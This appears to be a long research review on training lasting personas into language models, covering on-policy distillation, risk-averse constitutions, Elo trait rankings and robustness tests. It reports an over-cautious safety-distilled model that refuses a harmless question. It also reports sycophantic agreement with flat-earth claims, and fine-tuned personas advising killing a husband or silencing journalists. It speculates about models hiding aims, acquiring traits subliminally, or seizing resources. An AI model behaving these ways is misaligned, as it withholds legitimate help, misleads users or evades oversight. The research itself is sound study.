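where σ is the logistic function, μ is the average entropy in the batch and τ controls how sharp the switch is. The teacher in the first example above has an entropy of 0.375. If the batch average is 1.2 and τ is 1, then g is about 0.30, so the loss is 70% reverse KL and 30% forward KL, or 0.51 in total. The mechanism is thus a blend that leans one way or the other. It leans towards reverse KL at words specific to the character, such as a catchphrase or a term from the character's profession, and towards forward KL at greetings and fillers. Using either direction alone lowered the benchmark score to about 3.4.

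The researchers also hid the character's traits from the student in stages. For the first pass through the data, the student saw a 500-token version of the whole profile. For the next two passes, it saw only the character's identity and personality, while the teacher kept the full profile. They did this to make the student store the character's knowledge, style and history in its weights. Without this method, the score was 3.41.

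They compared the result with three other ways of training the same model: supervised fine-tuning on dialogues written with the full profile, distillation from a separate model with 72 billion weights (about ten times as many as the student), and reinforcement learning that rewarded consistency over many turns. In the tests, every model received only the short summary.

| Method | CharacterBench (1–5) | CharacterEval, persona consistency (1–5) | SocialBench, self-awareness (% correct) |
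|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.00 | 2.90 | 59.4 |
| Separate 72B teacher | 3.27 | 3.16 | 64.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.39 | 3.47 | 65.5 |
| OSPD | 3.51 | 3.49 | 67.6 |

The differences between the methods grew as conversations got longer. Between 10 and 60 turns, OSPD's consistency score fell from 88.2 to 83.0 out of 100, while the score for supervised fine-tuning fell from 82.0 to 60.0 and the score for reinforcement learning from 86.0 to 74.0. In one example, at turn 32, a user asked Holmes about his morning routine. The supervised model answered, "I usually wake up early and have breakfast," while the OSPD model began, "Routine is the enemy of the observant mind."

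The compounding-error argument predicts this pattern, and another comparison supports the argument more directly. When Xu and colleagues kept the rest of their method but took the training conversations from a source other than the student, the CharacterBench score fell to 3.29, almost exactly the score of the student with the 72B teacher. The teacher's size seems to have mattered much less than whether the student wrote the conversations.

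The results are less informative about whether the characters are now stored in the weights. OSPD beat supervised fine-tuning by 3.44 to 2.93 on characters that were absent from its training but came from familiar genres. That lead of 0.51 is the same as in the main results, so knowledge of particular characters cannot account for much of it. The model seems to have become better at filling out any character from a brief description. The characters come from a collection based on 771 books, and a model whose pre-training data often mentioned Holmes may need only a short prompt to portray him. A company that invents a new persona could not rely on such prior knowledge.

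With the full profile in its prompt, the untrained model scored 3.81 on CharacterBench, higher than OSPD with the summary. When both used the full profile, supervised fine-tuning (4.23) also beat OSPD (4.08). OSPD is useful to someone who can't supply a long description or doesn't want to process one in every conversation, but unlike character training, it still needs a short one.

Most of these scores come from judge models, though SocialBench counts correct answers. GPT-5.1 was used to filter the training conversations, discarding about 28% as out of character, and later to grade the models on CharacterEval. Without this filter, OSPD's persona consistency fell from 3.49 to 3.40, still well above supervised fine-tuning but below reinforcement learning. The team trained each model only once, so a small lead could be due to chance.

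In a blind comparison, six human annotators preferred OSPD to supervised fine-tuning in 62.8% of cases and preferred supervised fine-tuning in 18.8%. They preferred OSPD to reinforcement learning in 43.2% of cases and preferred reinforcement learning in 28.4%. The conversations had only five turns, so the results confirm OSPD's general advantage but not its slower drift.

### Training a preference for caution

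In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (September 2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues trained a single lasting disposition into the student model without describing it in its prompt, which is much closer to character training. They wanted models that are cautious with their own money, computing power and other resources. They reasoned that if an AI system with bad aims disliked risk, it might accept a modest, certain payment for cooperating with people rather than gamble on seizing far more.

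They defined the right amount of caution with a formula from economics, in which a gain of x dollars has the utility

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

For an agent of this kind, a coin flip between $100 and nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 · (−0.368) + 0.5 · (−1) = −0.684, the same as a certain $38. The agent therefore takes a certain $40 over the coin flip, although the flip is worth $50 on average. It still prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5, so a model that refused every gamble would have learned the wrong character.

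The team wrote twelve constitutions of 8 to 13 traits each, one for every combination of number of worked examples (zero, two or four), wording (declarative or procedural), and whether it listed values along the utility curve. A declarative trait begins "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control", while the procedural version begins "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". Three more constitutions served as controls. They described a risk-neutral character, a risk-seeking one, and the keeper of a small-town mineral museum.

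They trained two Qwen models, with 9 and 27 billion weights, and two Gemma models, with 12 and 31 billion. The teacher was the original model with a constitution in its system prompt, and it stayed fixed. At each of 500 steps, the student wrote four replies to each of 32 prompts about everyday decisions, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one. For every token the student had chosen, the program computed

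r = log S(token) − log T(token)

and made the token less likely if r was positive and more likely if it was negative. In the three-word example, choosing the third word gives r = log(0.2/0.02) = 2.30, and choosing the first gives −0.59. Averaged over the student's own choices, r equals the reverse KL of 0.563, so the program can minimise that divergence without adding up every word in the vocabulary.

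In the main test, the models chose from menus of gambles with exact probabilities, a format that Dhoot and colleagues had kept out of the training prompts. With a constitution in the prompt, all four models chose the correctly cautious option in 83% to 89% of cases. Training reproduced this in the Gemma models but much less in the Qwen models. The best Gemma students rose from 10% to 86% and from 14% to 91%, while the best Qwen students rose from 44% to 54% and from 19% to 39%.

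The amount of training made the most difference. With the constitution that worked best for it, the larger Gemma model reached only 21% after writing 2 million tokens, then 31% at 4 million, 74% at 8 million and 91% at the end, after about 27 million. A developer who stopped at 2 million would have concluded that the method did not work. But the smaller Qwen model, under the same constitution, peaked at 59% after 1 million tokens and then fell slightly.

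Declarative constitutions scored higher on average than procedural ones in all four models. In the larger Gemma model, the six declarative constitutions averaged 80% and the six procedural ones 57%. In the other three models, the gap was 4 to 6 percentage points. When used as prompts for the larger Gemma model, the two styles scored nearly the same, at about 87% and 86%, so the wording mattered only when the model had to learn the character. Adding worked examples did not generally help and often lowered the score.

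Dhoot and colleagues connect the effect of wording to the persona selection model. "I am risk-averse" describes who the assistant is, while "whenever X, I do Y" describes what it does in one kind of situation. The explanation fits the data, but the team trained each constitution into each model only once, and most of the difference comes from one model.

### What Gemma and Qwen each learned

The team concluded from the menu results that Gemma takes on the character more readily. They also tested the best student of each model on formats that none of the models had trained on. These placed the choice within a longer task, required a tool call, replaced the probabilities with words such as "likely", or asked the model to divide a budget. But on these formats the Qwen students did better than both their own teachers and the Gemma students.

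| Model | Menus: untrained | Menus: student | Menus: teacher | New formats: untrained | New formats: student | New formats: teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B | 44.3% | 53.7% | 84.6% | 55.3% | 89.5% | 82.2% |
| Qwen 27B | 18.7% | 39.3% | 85.8% | 28.1% | 95.0% | 91.9% |
| Gemma 12B | 9.7% | 85.6% | 87.3% | 47.2% | 77.2% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 31B | 13.8% | 90.5% | 87.8% | 52.6% | 75.0% | 84.5% |

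The instructions differed between the two tests, which may explain much of the reversal. In the menu test, every model had a system prompt with instructions to think briefly, leave out its calculations and return only the label of its choice. The new formats had no system prompt and left room for long answers. Under all twelve constitutions, the model is supposed to write out the expected utility of each option before choosing, and the Qwen students seem to have learned to do this. Their typical answers when dividing a budget grew from 370 and 740 tokens before training to about 3,900 and 2,500 after. A model that has learned to be cautious by writing out calculations will do badly when it has to leave them out.

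The larger Gemma student had learned something simpler. It typically answered the budget questions in two tokens and put nothing into the gamble. The untrained model had been almost as brief, but had put in everything. On separate questions where the favourable gamble was the right choice, the student was always wrong, while the untrained model had always been right. The menus behind the student's 91% score contained no options that would expose excessive caution, so a model that always played safe could have scored 100%. On menus that did penalise excessive caution, the student's score fell from 82% to 62%.

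The findings can therefore both be true if Gemma more readily acquired a habit of caution that showed even in one-word answers, while Qwen acquired a better-calibrated method that required longer answers. This is an inference from the lengths and scores, because Dhoot and colleagues did not repeat the menu test with room for calculation. The prompted Qwen teachers also did well on the menus, so the instruction to be brief can't be the full explanation.

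On the same tests, results were mixed on whether character training transfers better than training on examples. The comparison models had learned from worked answers or preference pairs in the menu format. On the new formats, they averaged between 46% and 57% for Qwen, far below the character-trained students. For Gemma, the strongest of them scored 85% against the character-trained student's 77% on the smaller model, and 83% against 75% on the larger. The comparison is also biased towards character training, because it uses the best of twelve character-trained students but only single runs of the comparison models.

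Transfer to other resources was uneven too. The larger Gemma student applied its caution to hours of computing time (81%, up from 23%), but not to decisions about saving lives and barely to a user's money. The result for users' money may be a success, because one trait in the constitution is to be cautious with the model's own resources and to follow users' preferences about theirs.

Preference for short-term reward also rose in all four models, although no constitution mentioned it. Averaged over the twelve constitutions, the larger Gemma model went from choosing the short-term option 7% of the time to 26%, and the larger Qwen model went from 33% to 72%. A character who takes a modest, certain payment over a large, uncertain one might also prefer to be paid sooner, and the persona selection model predicts that training one trait will shift related traits in this way.

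Training the Qwen models on the unrelated museum keeper persona produced about half as large a rise, so part of the change in Qwen may come from training on any persona by this method. The same training made little difference in the Gemma models. Tests for other side effects of persona training need a similar control.

### The case for and against on-policy training

The best argument for on-policy training is the evidence from long conversations, where the student's earlier replies affect its later ones. This training also gives feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one score to a whole reply. Because the student and teacher are the same model, the student doesn't pick up another model's prose style along with the character, as it could when GLM wrote the preferred replies. OSPD took 18.6 hours on eight high-end processors, between the 4.2 hours for supervised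 fine-tuning and the 38.5 for reinforcement learning.

But a teacher with more information is not always a better teacher. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave a safety constitution to a 4-billion-weight model that handles images and text, then trained the same model to match how it responded with the constitution in its prompt. Its score on one safety benchmark rose from 69% to 99%. But judges found it more helpful than the original model only 25% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Asked about training elephants for the circus, the original model described the methods and explained why many people consider them abusive. The trained model refused first and gave a much shorter explanation.

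With the constitution in its prompt, the teacher wrote shorter and more cautious answers, and reverse KL then pushed the student away from anything outside that narrow range. Robert and Qader call this narrowing "collapse" and consider it the dominant failure of self-distillation in mathematical reasoning. Personas whose constitutions prescribe short answers, such as the nonchalant one, seem especially prone to it.

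Wen and colleagues also tried adding forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy was high, much like the switch in OSPD. Helpfulness recovered to 46%, but the safety gains disappeared, which suggests that the switch will not suit every persona. This is consistent with the results of Xu and colleagues, because a role-play character can vary its greetings somewhat, but a safety rule has to exclude certain answers altogether.

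Self-distillation can also fail in mathematics, and *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports an explanation from earlier work. The teacher is given information specific to each problem, which the student will never have, so the student learns an average over many differently informed teachers. A single constitution largely avoids this because it is the same in every conversation. OSPD does not, because many different profiles could produce the same short summary. One failure that Xu and colleagues report looks like a result of this. When asked about a chemical reaction that was not in his profile, their Holmes sometimes invented a detailed but wrong explanation.

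A student that shares a base model with its teacher may also pick up traits the developer didn't intend. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) trained students on-policy with teachers that were built from the same base model and favoured a particular animal. After about 5,000 of its own replies, every student gave its teacher's favoured animal a higher probability than a matched control did. The hidden transfer that Maiya and colleagues hoped would fill out a persona in their second stage may therefore also bring in unwanted traits.

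A more speculative objection is that a model may already have hidden aims and behave well only to protect them. Training it on its own good behaviour might strengthen the link between those aims and the good behaviour. Text from another model would have no such link, so training on it might weaken the hidden aims. The same reasoning favours on-policy training for a model whose motives are already good, since it would preserve them. This reasoning is difficult to apply because a developer has to know which kind of model it has before choosing.

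When a model reasons in writing before it answers, on-policy training would normally score the reasoning as well. This could teach the model to reason in character instead of leaving a useful record of how it reached its answer. A developer could exclude the reasoning from the loss, though this might reduce performance. Dhoot and colleagues avoided the problem by switching written reasoning off during training.

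Neither they nor Xu and colleagues ran the full pipeline of Maiya and colleagues for comparison, so it is still unclear which method gives the more durable persona. The methods can also be combined. Wen and colleagues repaired their method by first fine-tuning the teacher on a mixture of safe answers and the model's own ordinary ones, so that the constitution no longer made the teacher terse. After on-policy training with this teacher, judges preferred the student to the original model 81% of the time for helpfulness and 78% for safety. OSPD also includes an ordinary supervised loss on written dialogues. Without this loss, the model's fluency score fell from 91.7 to 72.4 out of 100, and the model began to repeat itself and leave sentences unfinished.

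## Does the persona hold when it is challenged or the task changes?

Maiya and colleagues tested whether their personas had become the models' default behaviour. They offered each model a choice of traits, told it to stop acting, and had it continue a conversation that had begun out of character. They also compared the coherence of its replies with that of replies from prompted and steered models. The trained personas did well on nearly all of these tests, which used small models and short chats. In later tests, the personas showed much less when the models used tools. The evidence from larger models is mixed.

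### Choosing between traits

A model's answers to a personality questionnaire are a poor guide to how it behaves, so Maiya and colleagues looked at which traits its replies showed. A system prompt gave the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without announcing its choice. The model then answered a message from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GLM 4.5 Air, the teacher model in training, classified each reply by which of the two traits it showed.

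The list had 144 traits, which make 10,296 possible pairs. With 25,000 replies, each pair came up two or three times on average and each trait about 350 times. Maiya and colleagues turned the verdicts into a ranking with Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Here the players are traits, and a trait wins when the judge picks it over the other one on offer. If traits A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

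P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose a model's rating for "gentle" is 1,100 and its rating for "blunt" is 900. The 200-point gap gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 0.76, so the model should come across as gentle about three times in four when it has to choose between the two. After each verdict, points move from the loser's rating to the winner's, and more points move if the result was a surprise. If the maximum is 32 points, a common setting in chess, "gentle" gains 8 points when it beats "blunt" and loses 24 when "blunt" wins.

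Before training, most ratings were near 1,000, though the highest-rated traits differed between models. Qwen was more methodical and formal, and Llama more colloquial. Gemma was excitable, and its highest-rated trait was "anxious" when it was asked which trait it would most like to adopt. Training on the loving constitution spread the ratings much further apart and made the three rankings more alike. Their average Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, rose from 0.44 to 0.87.

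Some of this rise may come from better measurement. With about 350 verdicts per trait, chance alone can easily move a rating by 20 points, so traits rated close to 1,000 would change places if someone repeated the test. When ratings are further apart, their order depends less on chance, so the correlation would rise a little even if training had only strengthened each model's existing preferences. But the traits that moved fit the constitutions well. In Llama, the flourishing and loving personas both became less arrogant. The flourishing persona moved further towards ethics and away from sycophancy, while the loving persona became more contemplative and gentle. The misaligned persona became more argumentative and less remorseful.

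Maiya and colleagues attach particular importance to the traits whose ratings fell. They argue that the constitutions describe wanted behaviour, so a model that also drops the opposite traits has learned "the spirit of the constitution as opposed to just the letter". Two facts weaken this argument. Elo points only pass from one trait to another, so if some ratings rise, others have to fall. The constitutions also mention some unwanted behaviour: the loving one includes "avoiding harshness or judgment", and the misaligned one includes discouraging empathy and compassion. The falls are still informative, because the traits that fell were the ones you would expect and not a random selection.

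The paper calls these results "revealed preferences", but the test can't distinguish a preference from a habit. A model that always writes gently will appear to choose "gentle" whenever it is an option, whether or not it made any choice. The difference hardly matters to someone studying how a trained model comes across, but it would matter to someone studying what the model values.

### Telling the model to stop acting

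Maiya and colleagues reasoned that if training had only taught the models to play a part, telling them to drop it should bring back the ordinary assistant. They took 500 prompts from Pure-Dove, a set of conversations they had not used in training, and had every model answer each one normally. Then they generated the answers again with one of eight instructions added to the prompt, such as "Only respond in a way that feels most like you" or "Try VERY HARD to respond NEUTRALLY, without adopting any particular style".

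Because there were so many replies, a classifier scored them, using a small language model called ModernBERT to predict which of the 11 personas each reply came from. It was trained on normal replies from models given their personas in four ways: by system prompt, by steering, by stage one of training alone, and by both stages. Each of the three base models had its own classifier, because the same persona looked different in each.

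The score is F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of replies labelled as a persona that really came from it, and recall is the share of that persona's replies that the classifier found:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the sarcastic model writes 500 replies. The classifier labels 400 as sarcastic, and 300 of those came from the sarcastic model. Precision is 300/400 = 0.75, recall is 300/500 = 0.60, and F1 is 0.67. Averaging over the personas gives one score for each method.

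F1 suits this test because the classifier has no label for an ordinary assistant. If every persona disappeared and the classifier labelled all the bland replies "flourishing", recall for that persona would be 1, but its precision would be 1/11 and its F1 0.17. The other ten personas would score zero.

System prompts did badly, and the models often went back to sounding like a generic helpful assistant. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Training had the highest average across the three models, and using both stages worked better than using only the first.

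Steering may have done badly in Qwen because its strength was poorly chosen. Maiya and colleagues tuned the strength by hand, using 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. They reasonably count this hand-tuning as a drawback of steering.

The comparison with prompting raises a more basic problem, which is that a sarcastic reply raises the average score whether or not it is appropriate. When a prompted model is told to be sarcastic and later told to stop, most users would want it to stop. Several of the eight instructions ask the model to be its real self, and a model that is now sarcastic by default is arguably right to answer those with sarcasm. Others plainly ask for a neutral style, and a sarcastic reply to those is disobedient. A company that wants its assistant to keep its character against manipulation would welcome a high score, but a user who is tired of the jokes and asks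 for a straight answer would not.

### After a reply out of character

A model can lose its persona even when users don't attack it, because one bland answer makes another more likely. To test this, Maiya and colleagues had the original, untrained model write the first reply. The user then said "Tell me more", a trained model wrote the second reply, and the classifier scored only that one.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
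|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The distance from a perfect score fell from 0.21 to 0.05 in Llama and from 0.34 to 0.14 in Qwen, which is the clearest evidence that something in the second stage helps. The introspective texts would plausibly have this effect, because a model that has learned to describe itself as nonchalant doesn't have to rely on its previous reply to stay that way. The extra training alone could also explain some of the improvement.

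The test covers recovery from one bad turn. A model trained with OSPD, the role-play method that trains a model on its own replies, kept most of its consistency over 60 turns, but with a short character summary still in the prompt. The nearest evidence for a trait trained in without a prompt comes from *Persona Cartography*, which followed conversations with Llama 3.1 8B for 15 turns. The project lowered the model's openness, one of the Big Five traits, in several ways. A system prompt lowered openness at first, but it then drifted back to its usual level. An adapter trained with a modified version of the pipeline kept openness low throughout.

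So did activation capping, which limits how far the model's internal activity can move in a chosen direction, though the model's replies were slightly less coherent. Each condition had only about 20 conversations, and the researchers hadn't matched the interventions for strength, so the drift under the system prompt is more informative than any difference in level between the methods.

### Coherence

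A persona could remain stable under every challenge and still be unpleasant to use, as the steered Llama was when it answered a question about vaccines in capital letters and hyphens. Maiya and colleagues therefore gave GLM pairs of replies to the same 500 prompts and asked which was more coherent, given the traits the model was supposed to show. The table shows how often GLM chose the fully trained model's reply, as a share of comparisons with standard errors.

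| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 89.2% ± 4.2 | 93.4% ± 4.4 | 56.5% ± 6.2 |
| Steering | 78.4% ± 5.2 | 94.4% ± 2.4 | 82.1% ± 6.8 |
| Stage one only | 77.0% ± 4.1 | 75.4% ± 3.4 | 87.9% ± 3.1 |

The exception is Gemma, where the trained model beat the prompted one only 56.5% of the time. That is about one standard error above an even split, so it is not good evidence that training made Gemma more coherent than prompting did. Maiya and colleagues noticed that Gemma plays a prompted character with less exaggeration than the other two models, which would leave training less to improve. If they are right, the large wins for training on Llama and Qwen partly reflect how badly those models play prompted characters. A more capable model might play them as well as Gemma or better, and the advantage of training over prompting could then disappear.

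These numbers are also less reliable than the classifier's, because GLM was both teacher and judge. A trained Llama is sarcastic in GLM's style, while a prompted Llama has its own. If GLM's judgments favour its own style, they will favour the trained model for reasons unrelated to coherence. The comparison with stage one alone is less exposed to this bias, because both models learned from GLM's replies and the winner then trained on 12,000 of its own texts.

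The win rates also leave out every pair for which GLM picked a different winner when the replies swapped places. If that happened in 40% of pairs, a win rate of 90% among the rest would mean that the trained model won in both orders in only 54% of all pairs.

Maiya and colleagues also think their personas are more realistic, but they support this with examples rather than a measurement. They asked the misaligned Llama for advice as a user who was fed up with their husband. It asked which parts of the marriage felt "particularly suffocating" and wondered whether there was any justification for continuing. For contrast, they quote a version of GPT-4o that other researchers had made malicious by training it on insecure code, which suggested having the husband killed. The first reply is certainly more believable as coming from someone who means harm. But the constitution specified subtlety and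 the training on insecure code did not, so the contrast is better evidence for the value of a written description than for the value of the rest of the pipeline.

### Writing emails with tools

All the tests so far used chat, which is also what the models trained on. Assistants increasingly work as agents, carrying out a task over several steps by calling tools such as a calendar or an email program. In 2026, researchers tested the models that Maiya and colleagues had released on work of this kind. A long system prompt listed the tools and described the situation, a user set a task, and the model issued commands and received simulated results until it sent an email. The researchers then ran the original classifier on the email's text.

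They tested ten of the personas, leaving out the misaligned one because they had no access to it. On ordinary chat prompts, F1 was 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. On the emails, it fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. Models trained only on stage one scored 0.18 to 0.26, and untrained models scored close to the 9% accuracy expected from guessing at random among 11 labels. The personas therefore carried over to the emails to some extent, and the second stage again helped, but they were much harder to recognise than in chat. The size of the drop also varied a good deal between personas.

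The classifier was trained only on chat replies, so some of the drop may come from classification errors. It might identify the nonchalant persona by how it greets a user or shrugs off a worry, which an email about a meeting gives little room to do. Measuring how much of the persona remained would require training a second classifier on emails or asking people to read them.

The models may also have toned down their personas to suit the task. Someone who asks an assistant to email a colleague usually wants the message to sound like themselves, so a sarcastic assistant that writes a polite email is arguably doing the job correctly. To test this, the researchers removed the parts of the system prompt about tools and asked the models to draft the email in an ordinary conversation. They concluded that most of the gap came from the tool-using set-up and a smaller part from the email format. This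 makes it less likely that matching the user's voice explains the whole drop, though a model might also become more businesslike when it has tools and a job to finish.

The researchers present their chat scores as a reproduction of the original results because the scores nearly match the published figures of 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. But the published figures come from the test with a bland first reply, while the new scores come from ordinary first replies, with no bland reply before them. The match shows that the released models and classifiers work, but it doesn't confirm the earlier finding. The new scores also provide a baseline for the published ones. If the classifier for Qwen reaches only 0.86 on ordinary replies, then the 0.86 that Qwen scored after a bland first reply may mean that the persona lost almost nothing.

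A plain email does little harm when the persona is mainly a style. Whether the persona persists matters more for the flourishing and loving personas, because a developer who trains a model to care about people's welfare presumably wants it to do so while it works. The wording of an email is weak evidence of whether it does. A better test would give the agent a task in which its values should change what it does, such as an instruction to send a customer something misleading.

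### Replications and larger models

Maiya and colleagues trained only small models. Few people have repeated their tests independently, and those who did changed the method or ran far fewer trials.

*Teaching AI to Embody Characters* describes one person's 47 training runs with five invented characters, including a curious astrophysicist and an empathetic counsellor. The base model was again Llama 3.1 8B, but the training stages came in a different order, with introspective texts first and preference pairs last. On prompts designed to break the character, the share of replies that did so fell from 65% before training to 35% after. This supports the general finding, although a character that breaks in about a third of replies to such prompts isn't very stable.

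The scoring also seems lenient. Without a system prompt, 84% of the trained models' replies counted as in character, but so did 64% of the base model's. The base model had no information about the astrophysicist persona, so the scoring must have counted many ordinary helpful answers as in character.

The blog post *Open Character Training: Does model size matter?* compared Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters after training both to be sycophantic. When users claimed that the earth was flat, the small model agreed, while the large one praised their curiosity and then explained that the earth is an oblate spheroid. Training also changed the large model's ratings for the 144 traits less. The correlation between its trait rankings before and after training was 0.7, compared with 0.42 for the small model, and the spread of its ratings grew by 5.8%, compared with 14.3%.

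The paper concludes that the larger model has a stronger identity and resists the new one. The flat-earth replies fit this, because the large model didn't abandon its own view at the first disagreement, although the sycophantic constitution requires it to. But the ratings are weak evidence for the claim. They rest on 2,000 comparisons, or about 28 per trait, and with so few, chance can easily move a rating by 65 points. Measuring the untrained 70B model twice might also have produced two rankings that correlated at only about 0.7.

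The same project shows that a large shift in ratings doesn't prove a persona is deep. The sycophant trained with reinforcement learning spread the ratings the most, and their correlation with the original ranking was only 0.14. But the project's author considered this persona, which had repetitive openings, more superficial than the one from the standard pipeline.

*Persona Cartography* tried its trait adapters on models with up to 32 billion weights, but tested most of the larger ones only with questionnaires. An exception was Gemma 3 27B, whose replies other researchers had found to sound desperate when it can't solve a problem. Over eight turns of an impossible puzzle, an adapter for high neuroticism made its replies more frustrated and one for low neuroticism made them calmer. The adapters therefore changed the behaviour of a fairly large model, and the effect lasted under a kind of pressure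 that the persona's description didn't mention.

In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to the claim that training beats prompting. They gave GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI, the characters of Voldemort and Stalin, either by fine-tuning or with a two-sentence system prompt. A judge model scored how firmly GPT-4.1 claimed to be the character. The questions included a request that it "step out of any character you may have been playing" and say who it was. On every measure of identity, the short prompt did at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning. The result held when the team paraphrased the prompt and when it used a second judge.

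It is unclear how far this contradicts Maiya and colleagues. Larger models may follow system prompts better, as a reader of *Personascope* suggested. The fine-tuning also differed, using neither preference pairs nor the two types of introspective text. Voldemort, like Sherlock Holmes, is also a character who already appears in a model's pre-training data. All of these factors probably matter, but no experiment has separated their effects.

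The prompt's success also depended on the model. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how deeply a model adopted the prompted Voldemort persona, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35. Claude rarely refused the questions about its identity and mostly answered them as itself. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's character and safety training is the likely reason, though they had no version of Claude without that training to compare it with. If they are right, this is a case of a commercial model keeping its trained persona when prompted to adopt another.

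Their scores also depended on how the questions were worded. In one test, a model fine-tuned as Voldemort scored 0.80 when asked a leading question and zero when asked an open one. Maiya and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging over eight instructions, but their second-turn test used only one prompt, "Tell me more".

### Recognisable or faithful

The classifier can identify which of 11 personas wrote a reply, but this doesn't show that the reply follows the persona's constitution. It learned to recognize the personas from the models' own replies, so if training had turned the nonchalant persona into a caricature, the classifier would have learned to recognize the caricature. A few stock phrases could be enough for a high score, even if the model's replies didn't reflect most of the ten statements in the persona's description.

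In one published example, a persona adopted phrasing that made it easier to recognise but, if anything, less faithful to its constitution. The flourishing constitution says the assistant is not afraid to be direct, even when the truth is hard to hear. Maiya and colleagues noticed, however, that after the second stage this persona had begun to soften its answers with personal disclaimers. When a user wanted to talk a doctor out of an MRI scan, Llama introduced its advice with "As someone who cares about your health and wellbeing".

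A model can also sound like a character without acting like it. Berczi and colleagues asked several versions of their Voldemort, all of which had introduced themselves by that name, how a leader could silence critical journalists. The version that had learned the character from examples in the conversation declined to help, while a fine-tuned one recommended finding something compromising in the journalists' past. Both could have passed a test that only checked whether the model sounded like Voldemort.

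Human readers could judge faithfulness directly by comparing replies with the constitution. Maiya and colleagues relied on models for their scores and say that human raters and other judge models would strengthen the findings. Studies of personas made in other ways give some idea of how reliable judge models are. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), two people and GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly 120 replies expressed a persona. The people agreed with each other 94.8% of the time and with the model 78.55% of the time on average. The paper presents this as support for the judge, but the model disagreed with a person about four times as often as the two people disagreed with each other.

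Judge models do better at ranking whole systems, where errors on single replies can cancel out. For *Persona-Pruner* (2026), 50 people ranked the output of five role-play models on qualities including fidelity to the character. Their average rankings correlated at 0.87 with those of two judge models.

Agreement between raters also depends on the question. *Persistent Personas* (2025), a study of long conversations in character, compared a judge model with one of the paper's authors on 250 items. For some tasks it reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.96 on one task but 0.12 on another, where several answers were often equally good. On that second task, the raters gave the same verdict 58% of the time, when chance alone would have produced about 52%. Deciding which of two sensible replies is more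 coherent may well be this harder kind of task.

*Steering at the Source* (2026) used a design that would suit trained personas. Three people compared pairs of replies from steered models. They judged the strength of a trait only between replies that had both scored highly for coherence, and judged coherence only between replies that had both scored highly for the trait. This keeps a reply from being judged more coherent just because it is vivid. GLM's instructions to consider both qualities at once do not prevent that.

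*A List of Research Directions in Character Training* proposes tests based on a model's constitution. In one, an automated auditor would hold long, adversarial conversations with the model and look for breaches of its principles. Another would force the model to choose between two values that its constitution ranks, then check whether it follows that ranking consistently across situations. The eleven constitutions of Maiya and colleagues would need additions before they could be tested this way, because they are mostly lists of traits and seldom say which takes priority. The loving persona, for example, has to validate people's feelings and also guide them gently towards understanding, but its constitution doesn't say which matters more when a user's feelings are based on a mistake.

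## What questionnaires and repeated interviews show about consistency

Researchers can test a persona by asking the model about itself several times and checking whether the answers agree. This takes less work than comparing the model's replies with its constitution. Researchers call such agreement "consistency", but they use the word for four different things.

A persona has retest consistency if it gives the same answer whenever someone repeats a question. It is consistent across a conversation if its facts and manner near the end match those at the start. Its self-report agrees with its behaviour if it acts as it says it does. It has fidelity if it matches the description its developer wrote.

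Suppose a garden centre wants an assistant called Marta, a retired head gardener who says plainly when a plan will fail but never mocks anyone. Marta passes the first two tests because she rates her bluntness at 5 out of 5 in each of fifty new chats and sticks to the same forty-year career throughout a long conversation. But when a customer proposes planting lavender in a bog, she calls it a lovely idea, so her self-report doesn't match her behaviour. If the company retrains her until she laughs at such customers, she is as blunt as she says she is. She still lacks fidelity, though, because her description rules out mockery.

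Most of the studies that gave models a persona did so with a prompt. A prompted model has the persona's description in its context whenever it answers a question about itself, while a trained model has to rely on its weights. Consistent answers from a prompted persona are therefore weak evidence that a trained persona would be as consistent.

### Giving a model a personality test

The usual test is the Big Five Inventory, a list of 44 statements that the model rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements describe the opposite of a trait, and for those the researcher subtracts the rating from 6. This stops a model that agrees with everything from scoring high on every trait. Each trait's score is the average of the ratings for its eight to ten statements.

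Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave this inventory and a 27-item test of manipulative, narcissistic and callous traits to models with 1 billion to 671 billion weights. For most experiments they set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all the randomness from a model's choice of words. The answers still changed when they put the questions in 250 different orders. Even in models with more than 400 billion weights, the ratings of a single statement had a standard deviation above 0.3 points.

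A trait score varies less than the answers to single statements, because it averages several of them. If the errors on nine statements were independent and each had a standard deviation of 0.3, the average would have a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors are probably not fully independent, since the model answered all the statements in one conversation.

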